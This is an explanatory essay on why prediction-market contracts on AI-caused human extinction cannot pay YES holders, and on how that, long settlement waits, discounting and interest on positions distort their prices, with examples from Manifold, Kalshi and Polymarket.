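# Why markets on human extinction from AI cannot pay out, and what that does to their prices

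## What a contract on human extinction pays and what its price should mean

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays one dollar if a named event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise, so its price lies between zero and one dollar. Traders have bet this way on elections, economic data, sport and scientific results. Economists are interested in the price because it looks like a probability. If a contract costs 30 cents, its traders seem to think the event has about a 30% chance of happening.

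A doom contract pays a fixed sum if AI has caused human extinction by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Several exist, and at least one has drawn hundreds of traders. Whether their prices can be read as estimates of how dangerous advanced AI is depends on mechanics that hardly matter for contracts on elections.

### Shares, deposits and settlement

A contract's YES share pays a dollar if the event happens, and its NO share pays a dollar if it does not, so one of each always pays a dollar together at settlement. Their prices should therefore add up to about a dollar. If YES cost 30 cents and NO cost 65, anyone could buy both for 95 cents and be certain of a dollar, and people would keep doing so until the gap closed.

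A buyer of YES at 30 cents can lose at most 30 cents, and a buyer of NO at 70 cents can lose at most 70. Under full collateral, both pay that maximum when they trade, so the exchange already holds the dollar it will owe one of them and never has to collect from the loser. But the traders cannot spend their deposits before settlement. Anyone who wants to get out earlier has to sell the share to another trader for its market price at that time.

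At settlement, somebody checks what happened against the written terms, and the exchange pays the winning side. Fortune reported a typical case from Kalshi, a real-money US exchange. During a weekend of rumours about President Trump's health, the odds of Vice President JD Vance becoming president by the end of the year rose to 15%. At that price, $15 would have bought 100 YES shares at 15 cents each. If Vance had become president, they would have paid $100, with the other $85 coming from the people who bet against it.

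### How beliefs move the price

Suppose YES costs 30 cents in an election market, and a trader believes the candidate has a 40% chance of winning. If she buys a share, she gains 70 cents with probability 0.4 and loses 30 cents with probability 0.6, so her expected gain is 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = 10 cents. In general, a trader who believes the probability is q and pays p expects to gain q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p. A sceptic who believes the chance is 20% can expect the same 10 cents by buying NO, which costs 70 cents and which he values at 80. So everyone who disagrees with the price has a reason to trade, and each trade pushes the price towards that trader's belief.

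How far this pushes the price depends on how the exchange sets prices. On an order book, traders post offers and the exchange matches them. Suppose sellers offer 100 YES shares at 30 cents, 200 at 33, 150 at 37 and 400 at 41. The trader who believes the probability is 40% buys the first 450, because each costs less than the 40 cents she expects it to pay. She spends $151.50 on shares with an expected value of $180, and the cheapest YES share left costs 41 cents.

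An order book needs both buyers and sellers, and an obscure contract may not have them. An automated market maker is a subsidized program that fills this gap by always quoting a price and trading with anyone who accepts it. *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) names two common designs, the logarithmic market scoring rule and the constant-product rule. The constant-product rule is easier to follow by hand.

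A sponsor puts in $100, which the program turns into 100 YES and 100 NO shares. The program then keeps the product of the YES shares in its pool, y, and the NO shares, n, at 10,000. A trader who spends m dollars on YES adds m new shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. The NO count has risen by m, so for a very small purchase the YES count must end up about ym/n lower than it began. The trader receives those shares plus the m YES shares her money created, a total of about m(y + n)/n. One YES share therefore costs n/(y + n) dollars, which at the start is 100/200, or 50 cents.

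If earlier traders have bought NO until the pool holds 152.8 YES and 65.5 NO shares, the price of YES is 30 cents. The trader who puts the probability at 40% buys YES until the price reaches 40 cents, when the pool holds 122.5 YES and 81.6 NO. She spends $16.18 on about 46.5 shares, an average of 35 cents each, for an expected gain of $2.40. If the sponsor had put in $10,000, the same price move would have cost her about $1,618.

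A small bet can therefore move the price sharply when the subsidy is small. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such contract, on whether a major public statement would appear within ten days. It opened at 50%, as all contracts on that site did, and traders quickly bid it down to 10%. Bets of around 300 units of the site's currency, worth about $3, then produced visible spikes. A larger subsidy steadies the price but, as Dalen points out, also raises the sponsor's maximum loss under the logarithmic rule, so someone must value the price enough to fund the subsidy.

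### From a price to a probability

Traders rarely agree with one another, so the price comes to rest somewhere among their beliefs. A standard model of cautious betting shows where. Suppose each trader stakes whatever maximises the expected logarithm of his or her wealth. A trader with wealth w and belief q who buys x YES shares at price p ends up with w + x(1 − p) if the event happens and w − xp if it does not. The best x balances the two outcomes at the margin:

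q(1 − p) / (w + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p / (w − xp)

Solving for x gives x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)), where a negative x means buying NO. If traders deal only with each other, their YES and NO purchases must cancel out, so the sum of w(q − p) over all traders is zero. The price p is therefore the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If one trader has $100 and believes the probability is 20%, and another has $300 and believes it is 40%, the price is (100 × 20% + 300 × 40%) / 400 = 35%.

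Real traders do not follow the formula exactly. Dalen writes that prices often track average beliefs under mild conditions, though he warns about biases. He also calls the price a "risk-neutral" probability, meaning the probability at which the contract would look fair to someone who values a dollar equally whether or not the event happens.

The price of an election contract reflects the probability of the outcome reasonably well, but this depends on four assumptions that usually go unstated. First, the exchange pays the winners. Second, the payment is worth having, since a dollar buys about the same whichever candidate wins. Third, waiting for the payment reduces its value only slightly. Suppose a trader pays 30 cents for a contract from which she expects 40 cents on average. If the vote is three months away and she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, that 40 cents is worth about 39.5 cents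 today, so she keeps most of her 10-cent edge. Fourth, enough money can trade that a price far from informed opinion attracts people who correct it. If any of these assumptions fails, the price may still move, but the argument that it must move towards the probability no longer holds. A contract on human extinction puts the first two in doubt, because YES wins only when nobody is left to collect. The third is doubtful when the deadline is decades away, and the fourth when few people trade.

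### What the real contracts look like

Manifold is a website where users write contracts for each other to trade. Its contract *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* has unusually careful terms. It settles NO if "at least one human is alive on Jan 1, 2030", anywhere in the observable universe. The terms define a human as a biological creature who descends through live births from the humans of around the year 2000, or who could have viable offspring with them. AIs and emulated minds do not count. The contract covers extinction from any cause, so it is broader than a doom contract in the strict sense, but a YES holder faces the same difficulty.

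Those terms include no rule for settling YES. When users raised this in the discussion below the contract, a user replied that it should certainly settle YES if no humans are alive, though nobody could promise to carry that out. The same user suggested a way for YES holders to collect. If every human had uploaded into a computer, the biological species would be gone, but the former humans could still receive their winnings, assuming that Manifold still existed.

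Other contracts name AI as the cause. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing, showed "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which two people had traded, includes a contract on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Unlike strict extinction, that outcome could leave a few thousand survivors, who might in principle win. Kendiukhov, in *AI Doom Markets*, lists several more contracts, some of them his own. They include one on how AI will kill everyone, if it does, and another user's contract on whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would settle the applicable markets correctly.

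All of these trade in mana, Manifold's own play money, which users cannot cash out, according to a March 2025 copy of the help text with Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. At that time, the site also offered a separate option with cash prizes.

No large real-money exchange appears to list a contract on human extinction. Kalshi and the cryptocurrency-based Polymarket both take bets on AI, but on questions such as which company will have the leading model at the end of the year, as PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* reported. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

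A grim subject does not by itself keep a contract off an exchange. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counted 2,821 contracts on risks such as wars and bank failures across the two exchanges, with $3.8 billion in total trades. A small extinction contract could go unnoticed among so many. But if one had a lot of money traded on it, people who argue about doom prices would probably be quoting it instead of prices in mana.

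The 14% price on the contract for 2100 looks odd if one reads it like an election price. In the discussion under Manifold's 2030 contract, a user cited a range of 1% to 6% for extinction by 2100, taken from a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the arithmetic above, a forecaster at 6% should buy NO at 86 cents and expect it to pay 94 cents on average, a gain of 8 cents a share, and enough such buyers should push the price down. The tournament's figures are older than the price, so part of the gap may reflect a change of opinion. But a user in the same discussion noticed that a contract on extinction from any cause was trading below one on extinction by AI. If the deadlines match, as the comment implies, a change of opinion can't explain this, because extinction from any cause includes extinction by AI and so must be at least as likely. The user blamed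 the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a detailed story more believable than a bare one, and the poor incentives to correct it.

People interpret doom prices in three main ways. Some think the prices are too low, because a YES bet on human extinction can never win and so traders lean towards NO, as *Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues. Others think they are noise, because many of the contracts are illiquid, as Kendiukhov concedes of the ones he lists, and a few small bets can move the price almost anywhere. A third group sees them as opinion polls or public signals, in which people spend mana to register a belief or show it to others. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post called such contracts "mana-weighted polls", and *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same comparison.

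## The case that doom prices are too low

The argument that doom prices are too low is that only NO holders can live to collect their winnings. Scrooge McDuck, who writes contracts on AI disasters for Manifold, complains that YES holders "can't win mana without being dead". If traders act on that difference, the price of YES will be lower than their own estimates of the risk.

The argument starts from the four payments that a doom contract can make:

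| Share | Humanity survives | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| YES | $0 | $1 |
| NO | $1 | $0 |

A trader in an election contract cares about her payoff under both outcomes. In an extinction contract, she can ignore her payoff if extinction happens, because nobody would be left to spend a gain or feel a loss. In every outcome where money is any use to her, YES pays nothing and NO pays a dollar.

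If the Manifold contract for 2100, at 14%, paid in dollars, YES would cost 14 cents and NO would cost 86. A trader who puts the chance of extinction at 90% would normally buy YES, since she expects it to pay 90 cents on average. But if she ignores the outcomes in which she is dead, only the 10% chance that she survives matters, and in that case YES loses her 14 cents and NO makes her 14. Another trader, who reasons the same way but puts extinction at 1%, faces the same two results with a 99% chance of being alive to see them. His expected gain from NO is 13.9 cents and hers is 1.4, but both prefer NO to YES and to not trading, so their choice of share doesn't show that their beliefs differ.

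### Pricing a share by survival

The same reasoning gives a price for any contract, whether or not it mentions extinction. Let E be the event that the contract pays on, and X be human extinction before settlement. A trader buys YES at price p and counts only the worlds in which people are alive to be paid. If E happens and humanity survives, she gains 1 − p. If E doesn't happen and humanity survives, she loses p. If humanity goes extinct, her gain is zero, because money no longer matters. Her expected gain is therefore

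P(E and survival) × (1 − p) − P(no E and survival) × p

The two probabilities add up to P(survival), so this simplifies to P(E and survival) − p × P(survival). She breaks even when

p = P(E and survival) / P(survival) = P(E | survival)

This is the survival-conditional price. To write it in terms of extinction risk, let P(X | E) be the probability of extinction if E happens. Then P(E and survival) is P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)), and P(survival) is 1 − P(X), so

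P(E | survival) = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

Suppose, for example, that a share pays $1 if a fair die shows 4, 5 or 6, so it is ordinarily worth 50 cents. Then suppose that everyone dies if the die shows 1. P(X) is 1/6, and P(X | E) is zero because a winning roll is never a 1. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 / (5/6) = 0.60. Counting gives the same answer, since three of the five rolls that leave anyone alive are winners. A trader would therefore pay up to 60 cents for the share, even though it has only a 50% chance of paying $1.

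Another way to reach 60 cents is to imagine that the exchange refunds the price when the die shows 1. The share is then worth 0.5 × 1 + (1/6) × p, and setting this equal to p gives 0.60 again. No exchange will refund anybody after extinction, and under full collateral the trader has already handed over her stake, but the price is the same without the refund. If the die shows 1, she dies either holding a share or with an extra 60 cents in the bank, and she has no reason to prefer one to the other. The only assumption needed is that money is worthless after extinction, which makes her gain zero with or without the refund.

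An extinction risk that doesn't depend on the die roll leaves the price unchanged. If there is also a 10% chance that everyone dies whatever the die shows, P(X) rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25, P(X | E) rises to 0.1, and the price is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75, which is still 0.60. The price differs from the probability because E is linked to extinction, and a doom contract has the strongest possible link.

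To price one, set E equal to X. The probability of extinction given extinction is 1, so

P(X | survival) = P(X) × (1 − 1) / (1 − P(X)) = 0

The formula gives 0.9 × 0 / 0.1 for the trader at 90% and 0.01 × 0 / 0.99 for the trader at 1%. Both equal zero, so neither trader should pay anything for YES. The only exception is a trader certain of extinction. The formula gives 0 / 0 for her because she has no surviving worlds to count, so she doesn't care what she pays.

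The cause of the extinction also makes no difference. If E is extinction by AI and X is extinction from any cause, P(X | E) is still 1. The economist Bryan Caplan recognised this after he bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, on the end of the world. He wrote on Econlib (2017) that he would happily have offered the same odds on the world ending for any reason, because he couldn't collect in either case.

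This may help explain how extinction from any cause could trade below extinction by AI on Manifold. Suppose YES costs 10 cents on any cause and 14 cents on AI, with the same deadline. In an ordinary market, a trader could buy YES on any cause for 10 cents and NO on AI for 86, and be certain of getting at least a dollar for her 96 cents. But if she counts only outcomes in which she survives, the 10 cents she spends on YES is wasted. She would do better to buy only NO on AI, which lowers the AI price but doesn't raise the other.

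### Why no correction factor recovers the belief

If everybody reasoned this way, and enough of them traded, doom contracts would cost almost nothing. A price of 14% means that some people are buying YES for other reasons, or that few people think buying NO is worth the trouble. So the argument describes at most some of the traders.

The price does not reliably measure what traders believe, because some of them consider only the outcomes in which they survive. Among traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. A trader who considers only survival counts as 0% in that average, whatever she believes. Suppose sincere traders, who bet as if they could collect either way, hold 35% of the money and believe the probability of extinction is 40%, while everyone else considers only survival. The price is then 0.35 × 40%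 = 14%. It is also 14% if sincere traders hold 70% of the money and believe the probability is 20%, or if all traders are sincere and believe it is 14%.

No single factor can correct every doom price, though people sometimes treat the bias as a fixed discount. In these three cases, the factor that recovers the sincere traders' belief would be 2.9, 1.4 and 1. Choosing the right one requires knowing how much of the money is sincere, which the trading record doesn't show. A person who buys NO because AI seems harmless places the same order as one who expects extinction. Even if an observer knew the split, the beliefs of traders who considered only the outcomes in which they survive would still be missing.

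Decision theorists face a general version of this problem. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines the standard method of inferring people's probabilities from the bets they prefer. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti pioneered the method, and the statistician Leonard Savage later set out general conditions under which it is supposed to work. In Baccelli's example, a surgeon called Mr. Smith thinks an operation is equally likely to cure his wife or kill her. In one version, he would be downhearted if she died and would get only half as much out of any sum of money. In another, he would be devastated and no sum would matter to him.

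Let q be the probability he gives to her death, and k the value of a dollar to him if she dies, as a fraction of its value if she lives. He breaks even on a contract that pays if she dies when q × k × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p, so

p = qk / (qk + 1 − q)

For the downhearted husband, q and k are both one half, and he will pay 33 cents for a share he believes has a 50% chance of paying. That really is a discount, and anyone who knows k can undo it by solving for q:

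q = p / (p + k(1 − p))

Putting in 1/3 and 1/2 gives 50%. This requires knowing k, which Baccelli stresses can't be inferred from the bets alone. A husband who thinks his wife has a 50% chance of dying, but would value money less if she did, bets exactly like a husband who puts her chance of dying at 1/3 and would value money the same either way.

For the devastated husband, k is zero. He will pay nothing for any q below 1, so working backwards from his price to q gives zero divided by zero. Because his bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, the method still applies and implies that he thinks his wife can't die. But Baccelli points out that the same bets are compatible with any probability he might give to her death. A trader who has no use for money after extinction is in the same position. Baccelli concludes that no complete solution can rely on choices alone.

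Sincere traders can also push the price too low. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a post on whether betting markets can take existential risks into account, points out that people who badly overestimate such a risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Suppose two sincere traders start with $100 each and bet every year on extinction within that year. The pessimist puts the chance at 20% and the optimist at 2%, so the price starts at 11%. Each year that humanity survives multiplies a trader's wealth by (1 − q) / (1 − p), where q is the trader's estimate and p is the price. After one year the pessimist has about $90 and the optimist $110. After ten, the pessimist has $23 and the price has fallen to about 4%.

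Some of that fall is reasonable, since ten safe years are evidence against a 20% yearly risk, and an election market would adjust in the same way. But a pessimist in an election market would win money back from an occasional upset, while one who bets on extinction can never be repaid, because no market would exist after he was proved right.

Both mechanisms push the price below what traders believe, but that doesn't show the price is below the real risk. If doom contracts attract people who are much more worried than the evidence justifies, a price of 14% could be well below their average belief and still well above the real risk.

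### Testing the premises

The zero price rests on four premises:

- Nobody has any use for money after extinction.
- No heirs or causes are left for the winnings to benefit.
- The trader keeps her share until settlement.
- She would otherwise have kept her stake in savings, which extinction would also have made worthless.

If extinction means that no humans are left, money almost certainly becomes useless. Uploaded people might still collect on Manifold's 2030 contract, but only because of how the contract defines a human. A slow catastrophe is a more realistic exception. The post on futarchy gives the example of a nuclear winter that sets off a cascade of failures, and argues that markets would probably collapse after such an event but might not. If they survived, people could have some time to spend money as the outcome became clear. But a doom contract doesn't pay until the last person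 is dead, so a YES holder could use that time only by selling the contract.

The same post mentions the economist Robin Hanson's idea of trading tickets to refuges. A ticket gives its holder a place in a shelter, so it is most valuable in the worlds where a dollar is least valuable. If people expected their tickets to get them in, ticket prices should rise with the perceived danger. Tickets could help to price the risk of a nuclear war or a plague, but a disaster that no shelter can withstand would make a ticket as worthless as the YES share.

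People buy life insurance, which pays only after they die, because their heirs can use the money. Extinction would kill the heirs too. A trader might want her winnings to go to something other than humans, such as wild animals, but she would still need someone alive to carry out her wishes. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a discussion of how to bet on such events, points out that a personal bet on extinction is also a bet on the bettor's own death. Many people who trade a contract for 2100 will have died of something else by then. Their children can inherit the money if their NO shares pay, but no one would be alive to inherit a payout on their YES shares.

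The premise that the buyer keeps the share is easier to attack. If the price of YES rises while everyone is alive, the holder can sell and spend the proceeds, so YES could be worth buying for resale alone.

The two traders at 90% and 1% made the same trade only because both would otherwise have saved the money. If the pessimist would otherwise spend her 86 cents today, she would get to enjoy it even if extinction came later. A NO share is worth only 10 cents to her, so she won't buy one unless she can borrow the money. She won't buy YES either. So when pessimists would rather spend their money than save it, they stay out of the market instead of joining the NO side, and mostly optimists set the price.

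### If a few thousand people survive

Some questions use a population threshold instead of literal extinction. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is one such question on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of buying shares. The forecast stood at 2%, with 76 forecasters. A contract with this threshold could have living winners, and someone could check the result and settle it.

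This changes the price very little. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a person picked at random would have at best a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being among 5,000 survivors. If we generously assume that a dollar is worth as much to a survivor as it is now, k in the formula above is 1/1,600,000. A trader who believes the probability is 50% should then pay about 0.00006 cents for YES, and one who believes it is 90% should pay about 0.0006 cents. In principle, one could now work back from the price to the belief, but both prices are far too small to appear on any exchange.

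A self-interested trader with a very good bunker might have a 1% chance of surviving the disaster. If she thinks the disaster has a 50% chance of happening, she should pay about 1 cent for a contract that pays $1 if it does, and probably less, since survivors would want food more than dollars. So with self-interested traders, the price would depend much more on how many of them owned bunkers than on how likely the disaster was.

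### Whether traders answer in good faith

*Most arguments for AI doom are either bad or weak*, a LessWrong post, treats a Manifold price of 13% for extinction by 2100 as a measure of expert consensus. It then assumes that the traders have never heard the simplest argument for danger, adjusts the price for that argument, and still gets only 30%. If the 13% understates what traders believe because they couldn't collect after extinction, the same adjustment applied to their actual beliefs would give more than 30%.

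Defenders of such prices reply that mana isn't real money, so most traders are probably just saying what they think. They add that markets and expert surveys both put the risk at roughly 5% to 10%, which would be surprising if incentives had badly distorted one of them.

The point about motives seems fair. People who trade mana for fun may not care whether they can collect, and it is consistent with this that doom contracts trade well above zero. But if people trade to express sincere beliefs rather than to profit, the market loses its main advantage over a survey, which is that anyone who knows better than the crowd can profit by correcting the price. It becomes a survey that gives more weight to people with more mana. It also penalizes some answers, because a trader who buys YES and holds it will lose her stake if humanity survives, while someone who tells a pollster "40%" loses nothing.

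Agreement with surveys is weak evidence that a price is right, because surveys disagree widely. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, discusses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran in the summer of 2022 and also defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people. Superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and subject experts put it at 3%. The post's author had previously said 33%. With a range that wide, almost any price will be close to somebody's estimate. Traders also read surveys, so prices and surveys can agree without either being right.

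Readers of that blog's subreddit had raised the payoff objection against the tournament too, since nobody can be paid or recognised for a forecast after extinction. The post gives three replies. First, most of the prize money rewarded other things, such as persuading fellow participants, predicting smaller disasters along the way, and guessing what other people would guess. Second, the organisers mainly wanted honest impressions from people who had been right before. Third, humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether 0.4% or 3% was the better forecast, so nobody had much to gain by misstating their estimate.

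None of this helps a doom contract much, because YES pays only on extinction, anyone can trade, and a trader who buys NO against her own belief gets a dollar if she lives. The Manifold prices are higher than both of the tournament's figures, but that is weak evidence that traders aren't leaning towards NO, since the two groups contain different people and Manifold's traders may simply be more worried. A better test would be to ask the traders on a doom contract privately for their probabilities and compare the stake-weighted average with the price.

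## What long waits and discounting do to the price

The payment problem lowers the price of YES, but the long wait for settlement raises it. A NO holder does get paid, but only at the deadline, and the exchange keeps her stake until then. Manifold's contract for 2100 is at 14%. If it traded in dollars, a NO share would cost 86 cents and return a dollar in about 73 years, which would be a bad investment even for someone certain that AI is harmless.

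### Where sceptics stop selling

Savings that earn a continuously compounded rate r grow by a factor of exp(rT) in T years, so a saver needs to put aside exp(−rT) dollars today to have one dollar then. A NO share pays at most one dollar in T years, so a trader whose discount rate is r should never pay more than exp(−rT) dollars for it.

If YES costs p, a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at zero buys NO as long as its price, 1 − p, is less than exp(−rT), which means as long as

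p > 1 − exp(−rT)

In December 2026, a contract that settles at the start of 2030 has about 3.1 years to run. To a sceptic who is sure that NO will pay $1 and discounts at 4% a year, NO is worth 88 cents, so he has no reason to push YES below 12 cents.

| Settles at the start of | Value of NO at 4% | YES price where sceptics stop, at 1% | At 4% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $0.88 | 3¢ | 12¢ | 19¢ |
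| 2040 | $0.59 | 12¢ | 41¢ | 60¢ |
| 2100 | $0.05 | 52¢ | 95¢ | 99¢ |

This turns an apparent gain of 8 cents into a loss for the forecaster who puts extinction by 2100 at 6% and buys NO at 86 cents. At 4% interest, the 94 cents he expects in 73 years are worth about 5 cents today. If he left the 86 cents in the bank at that rate, he would have about $16 by 2100.

### Why the stopping point is not a forecast

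Sceptics stop correcting the 2030 price at 12 cents, but the price won't necessarily settle there. On an order book, nobody can buy a NO share unless somebody else buys the matching YES share, and YES buyers also have to wait for their money.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how this affects trade. Let b = exp(rT) be the factor by which a trader wants money to grow over the wait. A trader with belief q buys YES only if q is above pb, and buys NO only if 1 − q is above (1 − p)b. A trader whose belief lies between 1 − (1 − p)b and pb buys neither.

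That no-trade region is b − 1 wide. For 2030, b is 1.13 at a 4% discount rate, so two traders have to disagree by more than 13 percentage points before any price suits them both. For 2040, they have to disagree by about 69 points. For 2100, b is nearly 19, so no disagreement is large enough. At 4%, trade between people who hold to settlement becomes impossible once the wait exceeds about 17 years, the time it takes savings to double. Page and Clemen warn that very long contracts may attract no trade at all.

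All this assumes that a YES buyer values her winnings, but a trader who counts only the outcomes she survives does not. If the 2030 contract trades anywhere between 0 and 12 cents, she won't buy YES and the sceptic won't buy NO, so neither will move the price, whether it is 3 cents or 11. For 2100, the same is true between 0 and 95 cents. Anyone who trades in these ranges has some other motive, such as resale or fun.

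An automated market maker can produce trades without a willing YES buyer, because the sponsor's subsidy funds the other side of the trade. In the $100 pool that opens at 50%, with a 2030 deadline, a sceptic who demands 4% a year buys NO until YES falls to 12 cents. He spends about $176 on 240 NO shares, which pay $240 if humanity survives. His $64 profit comes out of the sponsor's $100. If the same pool has a deadline of 2100, he doesn't trade, because NO costs 50 cents and is worth only 5 cents to him. The opening price of 50% can then last indefinitely.

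Manifold's 2100 contract has fallen well below both 50% and 95%, so its traders can't be treating mana like dollars in a savings account. Mana earns no bank interest, and the relevant discount rate is the return a trader could earn on other Manifold bets. For someone who trades for amusement, that rate could be close to zero.

### Saving the stake or spending it

The payment problem seems to make betting against extinction sensible for any trader who would otherwise save the money, whatever she believes about the risk. But even for her, the long wait for a payout limits when the bet makes sense.

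If she puts the price of a NO share, N, in the bank, she has N × exp(rT) at the deadline, provided that people are still alive. She gives that a probability of 1 − q. If she buys the share, she has a dollar with the same probability. She prefers the share when

(1 − q) × 1 > (1 − q) × N × exp(rT)

The two factors of 1 − q cancel, which leaves N < exp(−rT), so her belief about extinction doesn't affect whether she should buy NO. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 90% and a sceptic who puts it at 1% both stop buying NO for 2030 when YES falls to 12 cents, because below that price they do better leaving their money in the bank.

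If she would otherwise spend the money on a holiday this year, a NO share is worth only

exp(−rT) × (1 − q)

Suppose a trader values a dollar paid in 2030 at 88 cents today and puts the chance of extinction before then at 20%. A NO share pays her a dollar only if humanity survives, so it is worth 0.88 × 0.80, or about 70 cents, to her now. She stops buying NO when its price reaches 70 cents, which puts YES at 30 cents.

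| Trader in the 2030 contract, at 4% | Value of NO | Stops when YES falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of survival | $0.88 | 12¢ |
| Puts extinction at 20%, would save | $0.88 | 12¢ |
| Puts extinction at 20%, would spend | $0.71 | 29¢ |
| Puts extinction at 90%, would spend | $0.09 | 91¢ |

The 88-cent figure usually applies to a pessimist with savings, who can buy the share and still take the holiday. The 71-cent figure applies to someone who has no savings left or would have to cut her spending to place the bet. Pessimists may well be more likely to be in that position, since a person who expects the world to end has less reason to save. Prepaid bets, in which the pessimist gets her money first, rely on the same preference for spending now.

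### Interest and loans

An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions. If it pays a rate i on the value of a share, the trader gives up only the difference between r and i. The stopping price becomes

1 − exp(−(r − i)T)

If a sceptic demands a return of 4% a year and the exchange pays 3.25% interest, the shortfall is only 0.75% a year. The price at which the sceptic stops pushing YES down then falls from 12 cents to 2 for a 2030 market, from 41 to 9 for 2040, and from 95 to 42 for 2100. If the exchange pays the full 4%, the sceptic can push YES to zero.

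Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket has since September 2025 (Maresca 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). In February 2026 the rates were 3.25% on Kalshi and 4% on Polymarket, and the Polymarket Guide still listed 4% for eligible positions in May. Polymarket's spring 2026 rules limit these payments to a list of contracts, mostly on elections and on whether particular leaders will leave office. None of the contracts concerns AI or extinction, and the most distant is on the 2028 US presidential race. Polymarket can change the rate or cap total payments at its discretion.

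Both exchanges calculate interest on the current market value of a position. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents. She then earns interest on $250, though she put in $500. A NO holder on a doom contract would likewise earn less interest if an AI scare lowered the price of NO, even if she still expected to win.

Maresca also notes that these rates resemble those on savings accounts and Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Someone who would otherwise buy company shares may want a higher return. A sceptic who wants 7% a year, and earns 4% interest from the exchange, still stops betting against extinction when the price falls to 9 cents for 2030 or 89 cents for 2100.

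Paying interest on only some contracts could even make the others worse. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that a trader can buy both YES and NO in a rewarded contract. The pair is certain to pay a dollar and earns 4% in the meantime, so traders would want at least the same return from an unrewarded contract. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see this effect clearly in the data, but it would apply to a doom contract that paid no interest.

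Loans against a position help for the same reason as interest. Manifold has at times lent users back part of their staked mana without charging for it, on terms it has changed more than once. Suppose an exchange immediately lends back a fraction f of the NO price, free of interest, and collects the debt from the payout. The sceptic gives up (1 − f)N now and receives 1 − fN at the deadline. Writing D for exp(−rT), he breaks even when

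(1 − f)N = D(1 − fN), so N = D / (1 − f + fD)

If the exchange lends a trader back half his stake, he stops betting against extinction by 2030 when the price falls to 6 cents, rather than 12. For extinction by 2100, the same loan makes little difference, and he still stops at 90 cents. The exchange would have to lend back 99% of his stake to bring that down to 15 cents.

Polymarket has another way to release money early on questions with several possible answers. Gebele and Matthes explain that a holder of NO shares in several answers can convert them into cash plus YES shares in the remaining answers. Imagine a contract for 2100 with three answers: extinction by AI, extinction by something else, and no extinction. If a sceptic buys NO on both kinds of extinction, at least one must pay, so the exchange can give him a dollar immediately. He also gets a YES share in "no extinction", which is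 worth 5 cents at a 4% discount rate. His two NO shares are therefore worth $1.05 together, so he has no reason to buy them unless the two extinction prices add up to more than 95 cents. Splitting the question lowers the stopping price for each cause but does not change the total.

### Bets on the Second Coming

The effect of waiting on a doom contract's price is hard to measure, since nobody knows what the price would be without the wait. The effect is easier to measure in a contract on something that almost everyone considers impossible.

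Polymarket listed a market called "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" Gebele and Matthes report that NO traded at around 96 cents for months. A trader who bought $1,000 of NO at that price would have made about 4.2%, after locking up the money for most of the year. The formula predicts a similar price. With a one-year wait and a 4% discount rate, sceptics should stop buying NO when YES falls to 3.9 cents.

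People staked about $3.3 million on this contract over the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

With nine months left, NO cost 97.3 cents. A commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (Neyman, 2025), a blog post about the contract, calculated that buying NO at that price would return 3.6% a year, slightly less than the 4.0% on a one-year Treasury bill. The formula gives a stopping price of 3.0 cents at that point, and the actual price of YES was 2.7 cents.

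The appropriate discount rate can be much higher than a bank's interest rate, because traders want cash for other bets. Another commenter on Neyman's post imagined a trader who had paid 97 cents for a NO share and then saw an election share at 70 cents that she thought had an 85% chance of paying out. She would sell her NO share for 95 cents, losing 2 cents, to buy the election share, which she expected to gain 15 cents on average.

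Neyman gives an example from the 2024 US election. As late as June, Polymarket priced a Democratic win in Kentucky at 6.5%, when he thought the chance was more like 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year to keep their cash available. If sceptics demanded the same return from a doom contract for 2030, they would stop selling once the price fell to 37 cents.

Other factors besides the cost of waiting probably kept up the price of YES in the Second Coming market. Polymarket pays traders for posting offers, and a commenter on Neyman's post explained that in contracts priced near zero or one, traders had to post offers both to buy and to sell to qualify. This gave them a reason to bid for YES even if they thought it couldn't win. Other commenters mentioned jokes, sincere belief, and the risk of a wrong settlement.

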